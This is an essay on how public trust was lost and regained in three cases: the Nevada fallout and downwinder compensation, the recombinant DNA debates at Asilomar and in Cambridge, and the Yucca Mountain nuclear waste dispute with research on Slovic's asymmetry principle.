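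Distrust of the AEC led to a demand for stricter and more independent regulation. But splitting the AEC did little for downwinders. The weapons programme went to the research and development agency, so the NRC had no authority over bomb tests or most of the waste from weapons plants. Most of the worst revelations about the 1950s came after the split, so they could not have caused it.

### Lawsuits, disclosures and compensation

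In the late 1970s Joseph Lyon and colleagues at the University of Utah found that the rate of childhood leukaemia in southern Utah had risen to about two and a half times the average. They had unknowingly repeated a federal study from the 1960s that found a threefold excess in two counties. Lyon told Congress in 1997 that officials had suppressed the earlier study after a meeting at the White House but had publicised a reassuring one on thyroid disease.

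Congressional hearings began in 1979, and the following year a House subcommittee concluded that the government had known of the danger to downwinders and failed to protect them. Lawsuits in the 1980s uncovered internal AEC reports in which scientists and officials had played down and distorted the evidence, according to The Guardian's *Hollywood and the downwinders still grapple with nuclear fallout* (2015).

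In 1982 Judge Christensen, who had rejected the Bullochs' claim 26 years earlier, ruled that the government had deceived his court. Two years later another federal judge, Bruce Jenkins, decided *Allen v. United States*, in which 24 claims were tried as representative of those of 1,192 people. He found the AEC negligent for failing to warn people adequately, monitor their exposure properly or tell them how to reduce it. Appeal judges overturned both decisions. In *Allen* they held that the law had given the AEC the right to carry out its tests, and that help for the victims was up to Congress.

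The AEC misled people who were exposed to fallout, and this is easier to establish than how many of them became ill. WILL's documentary *Downwinders and the Radioactive West* features radiation experts who say that doses were too low to cause widespread cancer. But Meyers (2017) found that fallout caused a substantial and lasting rise in deaths, many of them more than a thousand miles from the test site.

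Congress apologised in 1990 through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. Downwinders who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests and later developed a listed disease could receive $50,000. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused the disease, which would have been almost impossible for an individual. By April 2018 the programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to about 34,370 people, including uranium miners and workers at the tests, according to Undark (2019).

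Congress added more counties in 2000. The programme closed to new claims in June 2024, but a budget law reopened it in July 2025. The law raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000, covered all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, and allowed claims until the end of 2027. New Mexico's residents had waited longest, because the first atomic test took place there in July 1945.

The 1990 compensation law covered some affected counties and excluded others, which provides some rare evidence of how people respond when a government admits harm but leaves some of them out. *Domestic Costs Of Nuclear Deterrence* (Williams, Whiles and Pavri, 2026) examines whether the gap in turnout between the covered and excluded counties changed after the law passed. Across the three states, turnout in the excluded counties was 9% higher than expected in the presidential elections of 1992 and 1996, or as many as 100,000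 extra voters. Only about 30,000 downwinder claims were ever made, so many of the extra voters had no claim of their own.

Williams and colleagues had few counties to compare and no data on individual voters, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Turnout is also different from trust, since people may vote because they are angry with a government or because they expect it to listen. But the result is evidence against the idea that people who feel wronged by the government withdraw from politics.

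### Did fallout destroy trust in government?

The anthropologist Yates-Doerr argues that secrecy about nuclear testing badly damaged Americans' relationship with their government, and notes that trust began to fall in the mid-1960s. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) also described a "legacy of distrust". According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee judged that secrecy about the experiments and radiation releases it investigated had probably done more damage than the radiation.

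The national trust series does not fit the claim very well. Trust was still high in 1964, after more than a decade of tests and a nationwide fallout scare. It fell steeply during the Vietnam War and Watergate, when fallout was no longer a major public issue.

The later disclosures also do not explain the loss of national trust, which partly recovered between 1980 and 1985, the years of the House subcommittee's report and the Christensen and Jenkins rulings. An improving economy could have hidden some damage, but trust should not have risen if the disclosures were destroying it.

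A smaller or delayed effect is possible, because people who remembered the AEC's assurances may have been quicker to suspect officials of lying about Vietnam. National averages cannot test this, but comparing counties might, since Vietnam and Watergate affected the whole country while fallout varied from county to county with wind and rain. Meyers compiled fallout levels for each county and year, and *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023) maps the fallout from tests in New Mexico and Nevada. Researchers could match these data to the counties where people answered old surveys on trust. If fallout contributed to the decline, trust should have fallen further in heavily exposed counties than in otherwise similar counties nearby.

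Such a study would be difficult because the main series of trust surveys began seven years after the first Nevada test and included few people from any one county. Fallout is also invisible, so people in a heavily exposed part of the Midwest may never have known they were exposed. Researchers would need to compare places where residents knew of their exposure with places where they did not, and to check whether any gap in trust appeared during the tests or only after the disclosures of 1979.

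The evidence is stronger for downwind communities, but it is mostly testimony. Elizabeth Catalan, who grew up in St. George and lost her father to leukaemia, said she felt used and conned. Irma Thomas, another resident, counted 17 people with cancer within a block of her home. Such accounts leave little doubt that many downwinders came to distrust the government because of the tests. But people who testify at hearings are unlikely to be typical, and there is no survey of the same towns from before 1951 for comparison.

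Distrust also spread to places where claims of harm from fallout are doubtful. Yates-Doerr grew up believing that red dust from a nuclear test had killed her grandmother, who died in South Dakota in January 1955. Her own research cast doubt on this, because the United States held no atmospheric tests on the continent in 1954 and cancers caused by radiation usually take years to develop. Even so, she had distrusted the government since childhood because of this belief, and people elsewhere in the Midwest sent her similar stories.

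In Utah this distrust has carried over to nuclear power. In a February 2026 opinion article in the Deseret News, a former nuclear industry worker recalled the government's false assurances about testing and asked whether people could trust the NRC's new, looser safety rules. The writer wanted Utah to add public health experts to its nuclear advisory boards and make officials explain their safety standards.

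## Recombinant DNA: scientists who set their own rules, and the city of Cambridge

The AEC had played down the dangers of its tests. In July 1974, as Congress was preparing to break the agency up, a group of American biologists publicised a danger in their own field before anyone knew whether it was real.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the added genes as it multiplies. Most early work used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Researchers worried that a new gene might escape from the laboratory and spread.

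Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they had little data on the hazards and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

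### What the Asilomar meeting decided

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar bodies abroad, and 21 journalists. The organisers mainly invited people who did or planned such research and experts on its hazards. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes researchers as excited but also terrified of accidentally creating diseases, whereas Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that most participants were simply excited about the work ahead.

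At the final session they debated a draft statement and voted on it by show of hands. Almost everyone agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of precaution.

| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
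| Low | New organisms unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential for disease or ecological damage | Gloves, low air pressure so that air flows inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that could do severe damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

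The weakened bacteria were the most important safeguard, because they would probably die even if they got past the physical barriers. Standards would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. Some experiments stayed off limits, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Ethical and legal concerns had their own session, but the final statement deals almost entirely with accidents. It has one sentence on the problems that large-scale use might cause in industry, medicine and agriculture, where genetically modified food later caused a bitter dispute. It does not mention biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Yet *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* says the public often connected recombinant DNA with human engineering, and quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that mentioned "armies of obedient slaves".

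In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines that drew heavily on Asilomar. They ranked laboratories from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines.

### The hearings in Cambridge

By then Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard announced a public meeting in February 1976 with a brief newspaper notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory would be unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review the plan. On 8 June a local newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

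The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He strongly suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work in Cambridge. Vellucci called hearings for 23 June and 7 July. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople. He asked why anyone would put a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities when they could build a P4 laboratory somewhere remote.

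Residents picketed with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", according to Cambridge Day (2026). When people asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received. Nobel laureates also disagreed about the danger. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 research, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. With extensions, it lasted until February 1977.

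People in the dispute compared recombinant DNA research to nuclear weapons, but drew different lessons. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* quotes a residents' committee that thought an accident with DNA could be worse than one in a nuclear test, because death might be slow and painful. *DNA There Is Time to Think*, a 1976 opinion article in the same newspaper, said the race to build the atomic bomb had left no time to debate nuclear risks, and argued that this time the public could have the debate first. These comparisons are weak evidence that nuclear fear caused the opposition. Resentment of Harvard and the open disagreement among scientists were more immediate possible causes.

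### The citizens' review board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why its members would be ordinary residents. He argued that scientists were already divided, and that few people who knew the subject would come without a fixed opinion. If the board mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would compete for the neutral votes. He also cited the problem of scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest, a doubt about their motives rather than their competence.

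Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the members, who included two doctors, a nurse, a nun who worked as a hospital secretary, a structural engineer, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who worked on urban and environmental policy. None did biological research. Eight of the nine were still serving when the board reported.

The board worked like a jury, and the research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Vellucci had demanded "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety, which no scientist could give. Even so, in January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions.

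Those additions became law on 7 February 1977, when the council voted nine to none to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance required P3 experiments to use specially weakened bacteria and banned anything riskier. Laboratories had to train their staff, test organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect any bacteria surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one member from the community, and a new city committee would oversee all the research. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Vellucci had wanted to ban the research altogether but, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, voted for the ordinance after losing.

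Time's *Doomsday* reported that most scientists were relieved because the city's standards were only slightly stricter than the national ones. But David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city forbade experiments he wanted to do, though the NIH guidelines allowed them.

### Did openness earn scientists their freedom?

Defenders of self-regulation can point to a good record. The biologists gave up useful experiments before anyone had been hurt, and proposed rules that could loosen as evidence came in. Experts in infectious disease later agreed that the strain of *E. coli* most laboratories used could not colonise a healthy gut, and after fifty years there are no known public health crises linked to the research. Eight laypeople who examined the scientists' system for months kept it as the basis of their own. In 1977 the press expected a federal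 law that would also cover private laboratories, but Congress never passed one, and oversight stayed with the scientific community. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* describes how people have celebrated this self-regulation for securing public trust.

It is less clear that trust was the reason scientists kept their freedom. The danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, which would have weakened the case for a law however they had behaved. Some also campaigned against legislation. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it and, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, spent years opposing any legal regulation of the research. There was also no serious accident to test how much goodwill the scientists had gained by being open.

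In the short term, openness seems to have increased suspicion. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the pause as an admission of guilt, reasoning that scientists would not accept limits on harmless work. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had already warned in *DNA Biohazards* (1974), a memo to the director of the NIH, that calling the pause unprecedented implied that scientists had been irresponsible until then.

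Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) say in *Facts vs. Fears* that leaders in the field "quickly regretted" raising such remote risks in public. They attribute the alarm to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event as likely if it is easy to imagine. Discussing an unlikely accident makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely, whatever the evidence. They quote an earlier account in which the press first praised the scientists for acting responsibly, then focused mostly on the most frightening scenarios, and people eventually vilified the scientists who had proposed the pause.

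This probably describes the summer of 1976 well, but it does not fit the review board. Its members spent about 100 hours on the hazards, far longer than almost anyone else in Cambridge, and approved the research. A long discussion in which people could question both sides evidently had a different effect from a few alarming headlines. Silence was also risky, as Harvard said very little about its laboratory, and the way residents found out probably made them more suspicious.

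### Did experts narrow the question?

The main objection to Asilomar is that the scientists decided what would be debated. They discussed how to do the research safely but hardly touched on whether society wanted genetic engineering, for what purposes or under whose control. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars of science have long criticised the meeting as insular. The people setting the limits were largely people who wanted to do the work, and biomedical researchers also dominated the committee that drafted the NIH guidelines. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, argued that scientists stood to gain and lose different things from the research than most working people did. If so, an honest scientist could judge the danger correctly and still weigh it against the benefits in a way that others would reject.

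Before the Asilomar meeting, the left-wing group Science for the People wrote an open letter to those attending, saying that decisions of this kind "cannot be made without public participation". The organisers had invited journalists, so the meeting was not secret, but the journalists could only report what the scientists decided.

Cambridge involved the public in the decision but kept the question almost as narrow. Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, and the board declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond its scope. The law encouraged this focus because Massachusetts cities had broad powers over threats to health but no comparable power over the direction of science, so opponents had good reason to argue about germs and sewers. The board did insist that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not decide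 the risks and benefits alone.

Narrow questions are easier to settle. Eight people with no background in the field could agree unanimously on whether a laboratory was safe enough, and the council could turn their answer into law within weeks. They might never have agreed about engineering human beings. But agreeing that a laboratory is safe enough does not mean consenting to everything the technology might later do. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that the Asilomar strategy, which relied on containment, cannot be transferred to the editing of human embryos.

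### Companies that wanted the rules

In the early 1980s firms began using recombinant DNA to make drugs. Some in California moved to towns with looser rules. Biogen, whose founders included the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, chose Cambridge in 1980, partly to be near Harvard and MIT. Scheffler found internal documents in which a Biogen executive reasoned that Cambridge had already fought over the research, while nobody could predict what neighbouring cities would do. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive it. The 1981 version added health monitoring and annual inspections of companies.

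Biogen was avoiding the kind of dispute that arose in neighbouring Somerville, which had no such law. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, wanted to open a laboratory there and told the city that the early fears had been illusory. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, and one alderman asked how Somerville was supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists only five years earlier. The firm soon gave up the site and eventually moved to Cambridge.

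When Biogen applied to build a larger plant in Cambridge in 1982, no residents came to object. Familiar rules may have reassured them, but Biogen was also promising jobs and tax revenue to a city that had lost much of its industry. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that the company was welcome. About ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules by 2024, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Some suspicion remained, and in 2022 some opponents of a laboratory development in nearby Revere cited theories that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

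### National polls and the 2025 anniversary

Long-running national polls suggest that the scientists started with more goodwill than officials. By the time of Asilomar, trust in the government had fallen steeply, while confidence in the scientific community was still high. But their questions are too general to show what people thought of recombinant DNA, or what people in Cambridge thought of Harvard.

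In February 2025, scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) notes that American science funding was under attack at the time. The agenda was much wider than in 1975 and included the release of engineered organisms into the environment and the combination of AI with synthetic biology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the participants issued a set of "entreaties" but no single formal statement. The wider agenda may have made agreement harder, but they also had less need to agree, because no research was paused pending their decision.

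AI researchers have also used Asilomar as a model. A panel of them met there in 2009 to discuss the long-term future of AI, and a larger conference there in 2017 produced the 23 voluntary "Asilomar AI Principles".

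## Yucca Mountain: distrust and a nuclear waste repository

Cambridge accepted recombinant DNA research after a board of residents examined the hazards. Nevadans had no comparable role in 1987, when Congress made their state the only one to be considered for burying the country's most radioactive waste. Most of them opposed the plan, and nearly forty years later there is still no repository. Psychologists who studied the dispute collected unusually detailed evidence on fear and distrust. One of them, Paul Slovic, later proposed the asymmetry principle.

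### The waste and the mountain

Spent fuel is reactor fuel that has reached the end of its useful life. It is hot and intensely radioactive when it leaves the reactor, and it stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Operators cool it in pools of water and may later move it to steel and concrete casks. Pools and casks are forms of storage, which works only as long as somebody looks after the waste. Disposal would isolate it permanently, and the long-standing plan is to bury it deep in rock.

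The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave this job to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the weapons programme of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would license the repository, and a fee on nuclear electricity would help pay for it. In 1987 Congress amended the law to make Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas, the only candidate. The mountain is at the edge of the desert site where the AEC had tested its bombs. Nevada had no nuclear power stations.

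In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman describe Nevada's resistance up to 1991. In June 1989 the Nevada legislature made it illegal for any person or government body to store high-level waste in the state. The governor then told state agencies to disregard the department's applications for the environmental permits it needed to study the mountain. A federal appeals court ordered Nevada to issue the permits in September 1990, and the Supreme Court let that ruling stand.

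Nevada lost in court but delayed the repository. John O'Leary, a former Energy Department official, had predicted that a determined state would win such a contest. He reasoned that the courts would strike down each obstacle the state raised, but that years would pass and the project would be lost in practice.

Congress overrode Nevada's formal veto in 2002, and the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but President Obama then decided to end the project. *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Congress last funded the project more than a decade ago. By then the government had spent nearly $15 billion. OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department cited no technical or safety problem when it moved to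 end the work.

The lack of a stated safety problem does not prove the design was safe. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*, the hearing that would have tested the design is still suspended, and nobody has authorised construction.

In 1991, Slovic and colleagues cited a projection that nuclear waste would reach about 85,000 metric tons by 2035, but the total has already passed 95,000, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026). The Yucca Mountain repository, designed for about 70,000 metric tons, could no longer hold all of it.

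### What Nevadans and other Americans thought

In autumn 1989, Slovic's colleague James Flynn and others surveyed more than 2,500 people by telephone. They drew separate samples from the whole country, Nevada and southern California, where the largest group of visitors to Nevada came from.

Perceived risk was very high. When interviewers asked people how close they would be willing to live to various facilities, the median answer for a nuclear waste repository was 200 miles in all three samples. That was twice the distance for a chemical landfill and three to eight times the distance for an oil refinery, a pesticide factory or a nuclear power station. Many engineers found this baffling. Slovic and colleagues quote one technical expert who called high-level waste disposal a "non-risk".

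Distrust was also widespread. Nationally, 68.1% disagreed that the Energy Department could be trusted to disclose accidents and serious problems promptly and fully. That question was about honesty, but there were also grounds to doubt the department's competence. In November 1989 it admitted it was dissatisfied with its technical work on Yucca Mountain and would more or less start again.

Many people also thought the plan was unfair. Three-quarters of the national sample said a state that produced no high-level waste should not have to host the repository. Most people in the national and Californian samples judged a single national repository to be the least fair of five options, which included storing waste at each plant or in each state.

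In Nevada, 69.4% of respondents said they would vote against the repository and 14.4% for it. By March 1991 the share opposed had risen to 80.2%. Trust in the Energy Department and the NRC fell over the same period, while trust in Nevada's governor and legislature rose strongly.

The surveys cannot show whether trust in the department fell before opposition to the repository rose, or after. Falling trust may have caused the opposition. But the state was suing the federal government during these years, and its leaders were campaigning against the project. Nevadans may have opposed the repository because a governor they trusted did, and then come to trust the department less because it was on the other side.

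Most Nevadans would not accept the federal government's decision, but 74% supported the state law that banned the waste, a stricter rule from an authority they trusted more. When interviewers asked whether Nevada should stop fighting and make a deal, 19.6% agreed, while 73.6% wanted it to keep fighting even if that meant turning down federal benefits.

Congress had separated the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power, but Nevadans still ranked it with the Energy Department and Congress as the institutions they trusted least on Yucca Mountain. Its legal independence evidently did not persuade them that it was independent of the federal government's wish to find a site.

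### Did fear of the bomb spread to nuclear waste?

In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart argues that nuclear fear began before anyone had built a bomb or a reactor. As Slovic and colleagues summarise his argument, people had for centuries told stories of transmutation, in which something passes through destruction and is reborn. In the early twentieth century they attached these ideas to radioactivity. They imagined rays that could bring a hideous death or miraculous new life, mad scientists with monsters, and weapons that could destroy the world.

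These stories contained hope as well as dread. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the dread came to dominate because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made it real, and that people then extended it from weapons to nuclear power and its waste. If so, this would be a clear case of spillover from one technology to another.

Their word-association study provides a partial test. Interviewers asked 3,334 people for the first thoughts or images that an underground nuclear waste repository brought to mind. The respondents came from the three 1989 samples and a separate survey of 802 residents of Phoenix, Arizona. They answered before hearing any questions about their attitudes, so those questions could not have suggested the answers.

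They gave exactly 10,000 associations, which the researchers sorted into 13 categories. The two largest were negative consequences, such as danger and death, and negative concepts, such as "bad" and "scary". Together they made up over 56% of the associations. The table shows some of the groups within these two categories, along with a few others.

| Association with a nuclear waste repository | Number out of 10,000 |
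|---|---|
| Dangerous or toxic | 1,683 |
| Death or sickness | 783 |
| Environmental damage | 692 |
| Bad or otherwise negative | 681 |
| Scary | 401 |
| Not near me | 273 |
| War, annihilation, weapons or the military | 232 |
| "Safe" | 37 |
| Critical of decision-makers or the process | 32 |

Positive associations were rare. A general positive category made up 1% of the total, and "necessary", employment and money added another 2.5%. Men and women of different ages, incomes and political views gave similar answers.

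The associations were also closely related to how people said they would vote. Nevadans rated each of their associations from positive to negative. More than 90% of those whose first association was very negative said they would vote against the repository, while more than half of those whose first association was positive said they would vote for it. But people who already opposed the project would naturally think of negative things, so this does not prove that the associations caused the opposition.

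The study is strong evidence that people dreaded nuclear waste, but only weak evidence that the dread came from the bomb. About 2% of the associations concerned war or weapons. People could just as easily associate danger, death and pollution with a leaking chemical dump, but the researchers did not ask for associations with one. People wanted to live much further from nuclear waste than from a chemical landfill, which suggests some additional fear of nuclear waste, but we can't tell from the distances where that fear came from.

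Slovic and colleagues could reply that people may have learned to dread anything nuclear because of the bomb without thinking of the bomb every time. In support, they cite a study from before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, in which people described a typical reactor accident in terms resembling the aftermath of a nuclear war. In another study they cite, people's images of nuclear war resembled the later images of a repository.

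However, people could have picked up such images elsewhere. The earliest technical studies of reactor safety described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths and devastation over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and these estimates received enormous publicity. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the estimates probably contributed to the images.

Nevadans gave much the same associations as people elsewhere, even though their state had hosted the AEC's bomb tests. This also counts against a simple version of the theory, because if experience of weapons had fed the fear of waste, their answers should probably have been different. However, many of them may have moved to Nevada after the tests ended.

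In August 1945, most Americans welcomed the bomb's development, partly, in George Gallup's view, because they hoped for useful atomic energy. Americans were therefore still hopeful after the news of Hiroshima, and later events such as the fallout scare and reactor accidents must have caused much of the later loss of hope.

Distrust of the Energy Department is easier to connect with weapons. The department ran the country's weapons plants, where decades of mishandled waste had caused contamination that would cost more than $150 billion to clean up. The public had also just learned that the plant at Hanford, in Washington state, had released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s. People who doubted the department's promises about Yucca Mountain could point to its record with the same kind of material.

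Only 32 associations criticised the decision-makers or the process, even though two-thirds of people expressed distrust when interviewers asked them directly. People's first associations can evidently leave out opinions they hold. They may also leave out views about the bomb, so the low number of associations with war does not rule out spillover.

A better test would be to ask some people about a nuclear repository and others about an equally hazardous chemical one, after reminding half of each group about nuclear weapons. If the reminder increased fear of the nuclear site much more than fear of the chemical site, that would be good evidence that fear of nuclear weapons spills over to nuclear waste.

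### The asymmetry principle

Slovic and colleagues compared the Energy Department to a bookkeeper. A single theft is enough to convince an employer that the bookkeeper is dishonest, and a hundred honest acts afterwards will probably do little to change the employer's mind. The researchers therefore thought the department was naive to expect a new organisational chart and a promise of better science to restore trust.

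Slovic tested the idea in an experiment published in 1993. A group of 103 students read 45 invented news events about a nuclear power station. For each event, they said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

Some of the good and bad events were opposites. For example, 18.3% of the students rated the effect on their trust a 6 or 7 when the news was that people living near the plant were healthier than average, compared with 50.0% when the news was that they were less healthy than average.

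The most effective good news was that a local board would have the power to close the plant, which 38.4% of the students rated at 6 or 7. This change in governance, which would let others overrule the managers, would increase the students' trust in the managers more than good performance would.

*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a reanalysis of all the students' ratings. Bad events lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good events raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and drunken employees lowered trust the most. A year without problems ranked near the bottom of the good events, only a few places above donations to local charities.

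Slovic's explanation was partly that an accident or a lie is more visible than a day of safe reactor operation, because it is a definite event that journalists can report. People also tend to give bad news more weight than good news. Once they distrust an organisation, they interpret new information in ways that confirm the distrust.

Reacting more strongly to bad news than to good news may also be more reasonable than it looks. A badly run plant could make its neighbours ill, but even a very well-run one is unlikely to make them healthier than average. Poor health near the plant would therefore be stronger evidence about its managers than good health would be. The experiment measured how students expected to react to imaginary news, and reactions to real news may be smaller.

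### Retests on nuclear power and other industries

In later experiments, the size of the asymmetry depended on what people already thought of an industry. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, surveyed people about the nuclear and food industries. After both good and bad news, people who had distrusted an industry still trusted it less than those who had trusted it. In the nuclear study, people with low trust also found bad news more informative than good news.

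In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) then compared nuclear power with the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. They invented six good and six bad pieces of news and attributed the same news to either industry. Bad news had the larger effect overall for nuclear power, as Slovic had found, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals.

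They also separated news of single events from news of general policies. A policy, such as careful selection and training of staff, applies on many future occasions, so it should reveal more about an organisation than one incident does. In the nuclear part of this experiment, good policies raised trust by 1.69 points and bad policies lowered it by 1.68, so the asymmetry disappeared. It remained for single events, where good news raised trust by 0.83 points and bad news lowered it by 1.55.

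White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) had already found a similar result in *Trust in Risky Messages*, using experiments on reactions to messages about food additives. Eiser and White report that negative messages about food colourings affected trust more than positive ones only among people who already disliked colourings. With vitamins, which people generally like, positive messages tended to have the greater effect.

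Other researchers have found the asymmetry outside the nuclear industry. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) reported results consistent with it from 393 student nurses given information about risks at work. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found it in British attitudes to genetically modified food. The asymmetry is therefore common, but it does not hold in every case.

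A real disaster also changed opinion less than the principle might suggest. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew modestly, both to an existing plant about 16 km away and to new plants, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

These results are only slightly more encouraging for the Energy Department than Slovic's. Most Nevadans already distrusted the department, so they were likely to discount its good news. It hoped to win people over by showing them how safely it managed waste, but each demonstration is a single good event, the kind of news that had the smallest effect. A binding policy would probably have worked better, especially one that gave Nevadans some control.

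### How much does trust explain?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thinks researchers have exaggerated the importance of trust. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), he reports that the correlation between trust and perceived risk is only about 0.3, which means the two share about 9% of their variation (0.3 squared). Knowing whether a person trusts those in charge therefore does little to help predict how dangerous that person thinks a technology is.

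Sjöberg suggests instead that people believe science itself has limits. A person may think the engineers are honest and skilled but still suspect that the technology has undiscovered effects. In Sjöberg's studies, this belief explained perceived risk better than trust did, among both politicians and the public. Nuclear waste experts, by contrast, seemed to think that little in their field was unknown.

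This fits Yucca Mountain well, because the waste will outlast any organisation that could be responsible for it. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, criticised the Energy Department in 1990 for promising unattainable levels of safety on a rigid schedule. It thought the department should admit the uncertainties and change its design as it learned more. Slovic and colleagues worried that such openness might increase concern and reduce trust further. If Sjöberg is right, many people already assumed that the experts did not know everything, so an admission might have surprised them less than Slovic and colleagues feared.

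In *Explaining Individual Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2004) later analysed answers from 2,523 people in municipalities debating whether to accept nuclear waste. Four factors accounted for about 65% of the variation in perceived risk: fear of radiation, attitude to nuclear power, the expected severity of an accident, and a general tendency to see all risks as large or small. Trust had some support as an explanation in a simpler model. Critics object that fear of radiation and fear of nuclear waste are nearly the same. Sjöberg rejects this, but even if the two are distinct, the result does not explain why people fear radiation.

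Some researchers have replied that trust still matters. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) reviews the research and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. An average across many hazards could hide cases in which trust matters a great deal. But Siegrist also concedes that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause. People may dislike a technology first and distrust its managers as a result.

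An earlier, influential version of this reply held that trust matters when people feel they know little about a hazard, because they then have to rely on someone else's judgment. Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found this pattern among 90 students in 2000. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted the earlier finding. Further analysis suggested that trust may matter more when people feel they have too little personal control over a danger, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in detail beforehand, so the idea needs a separate test. If it holds up, it would apply to Nevadans, who had very little control over the federal decision.

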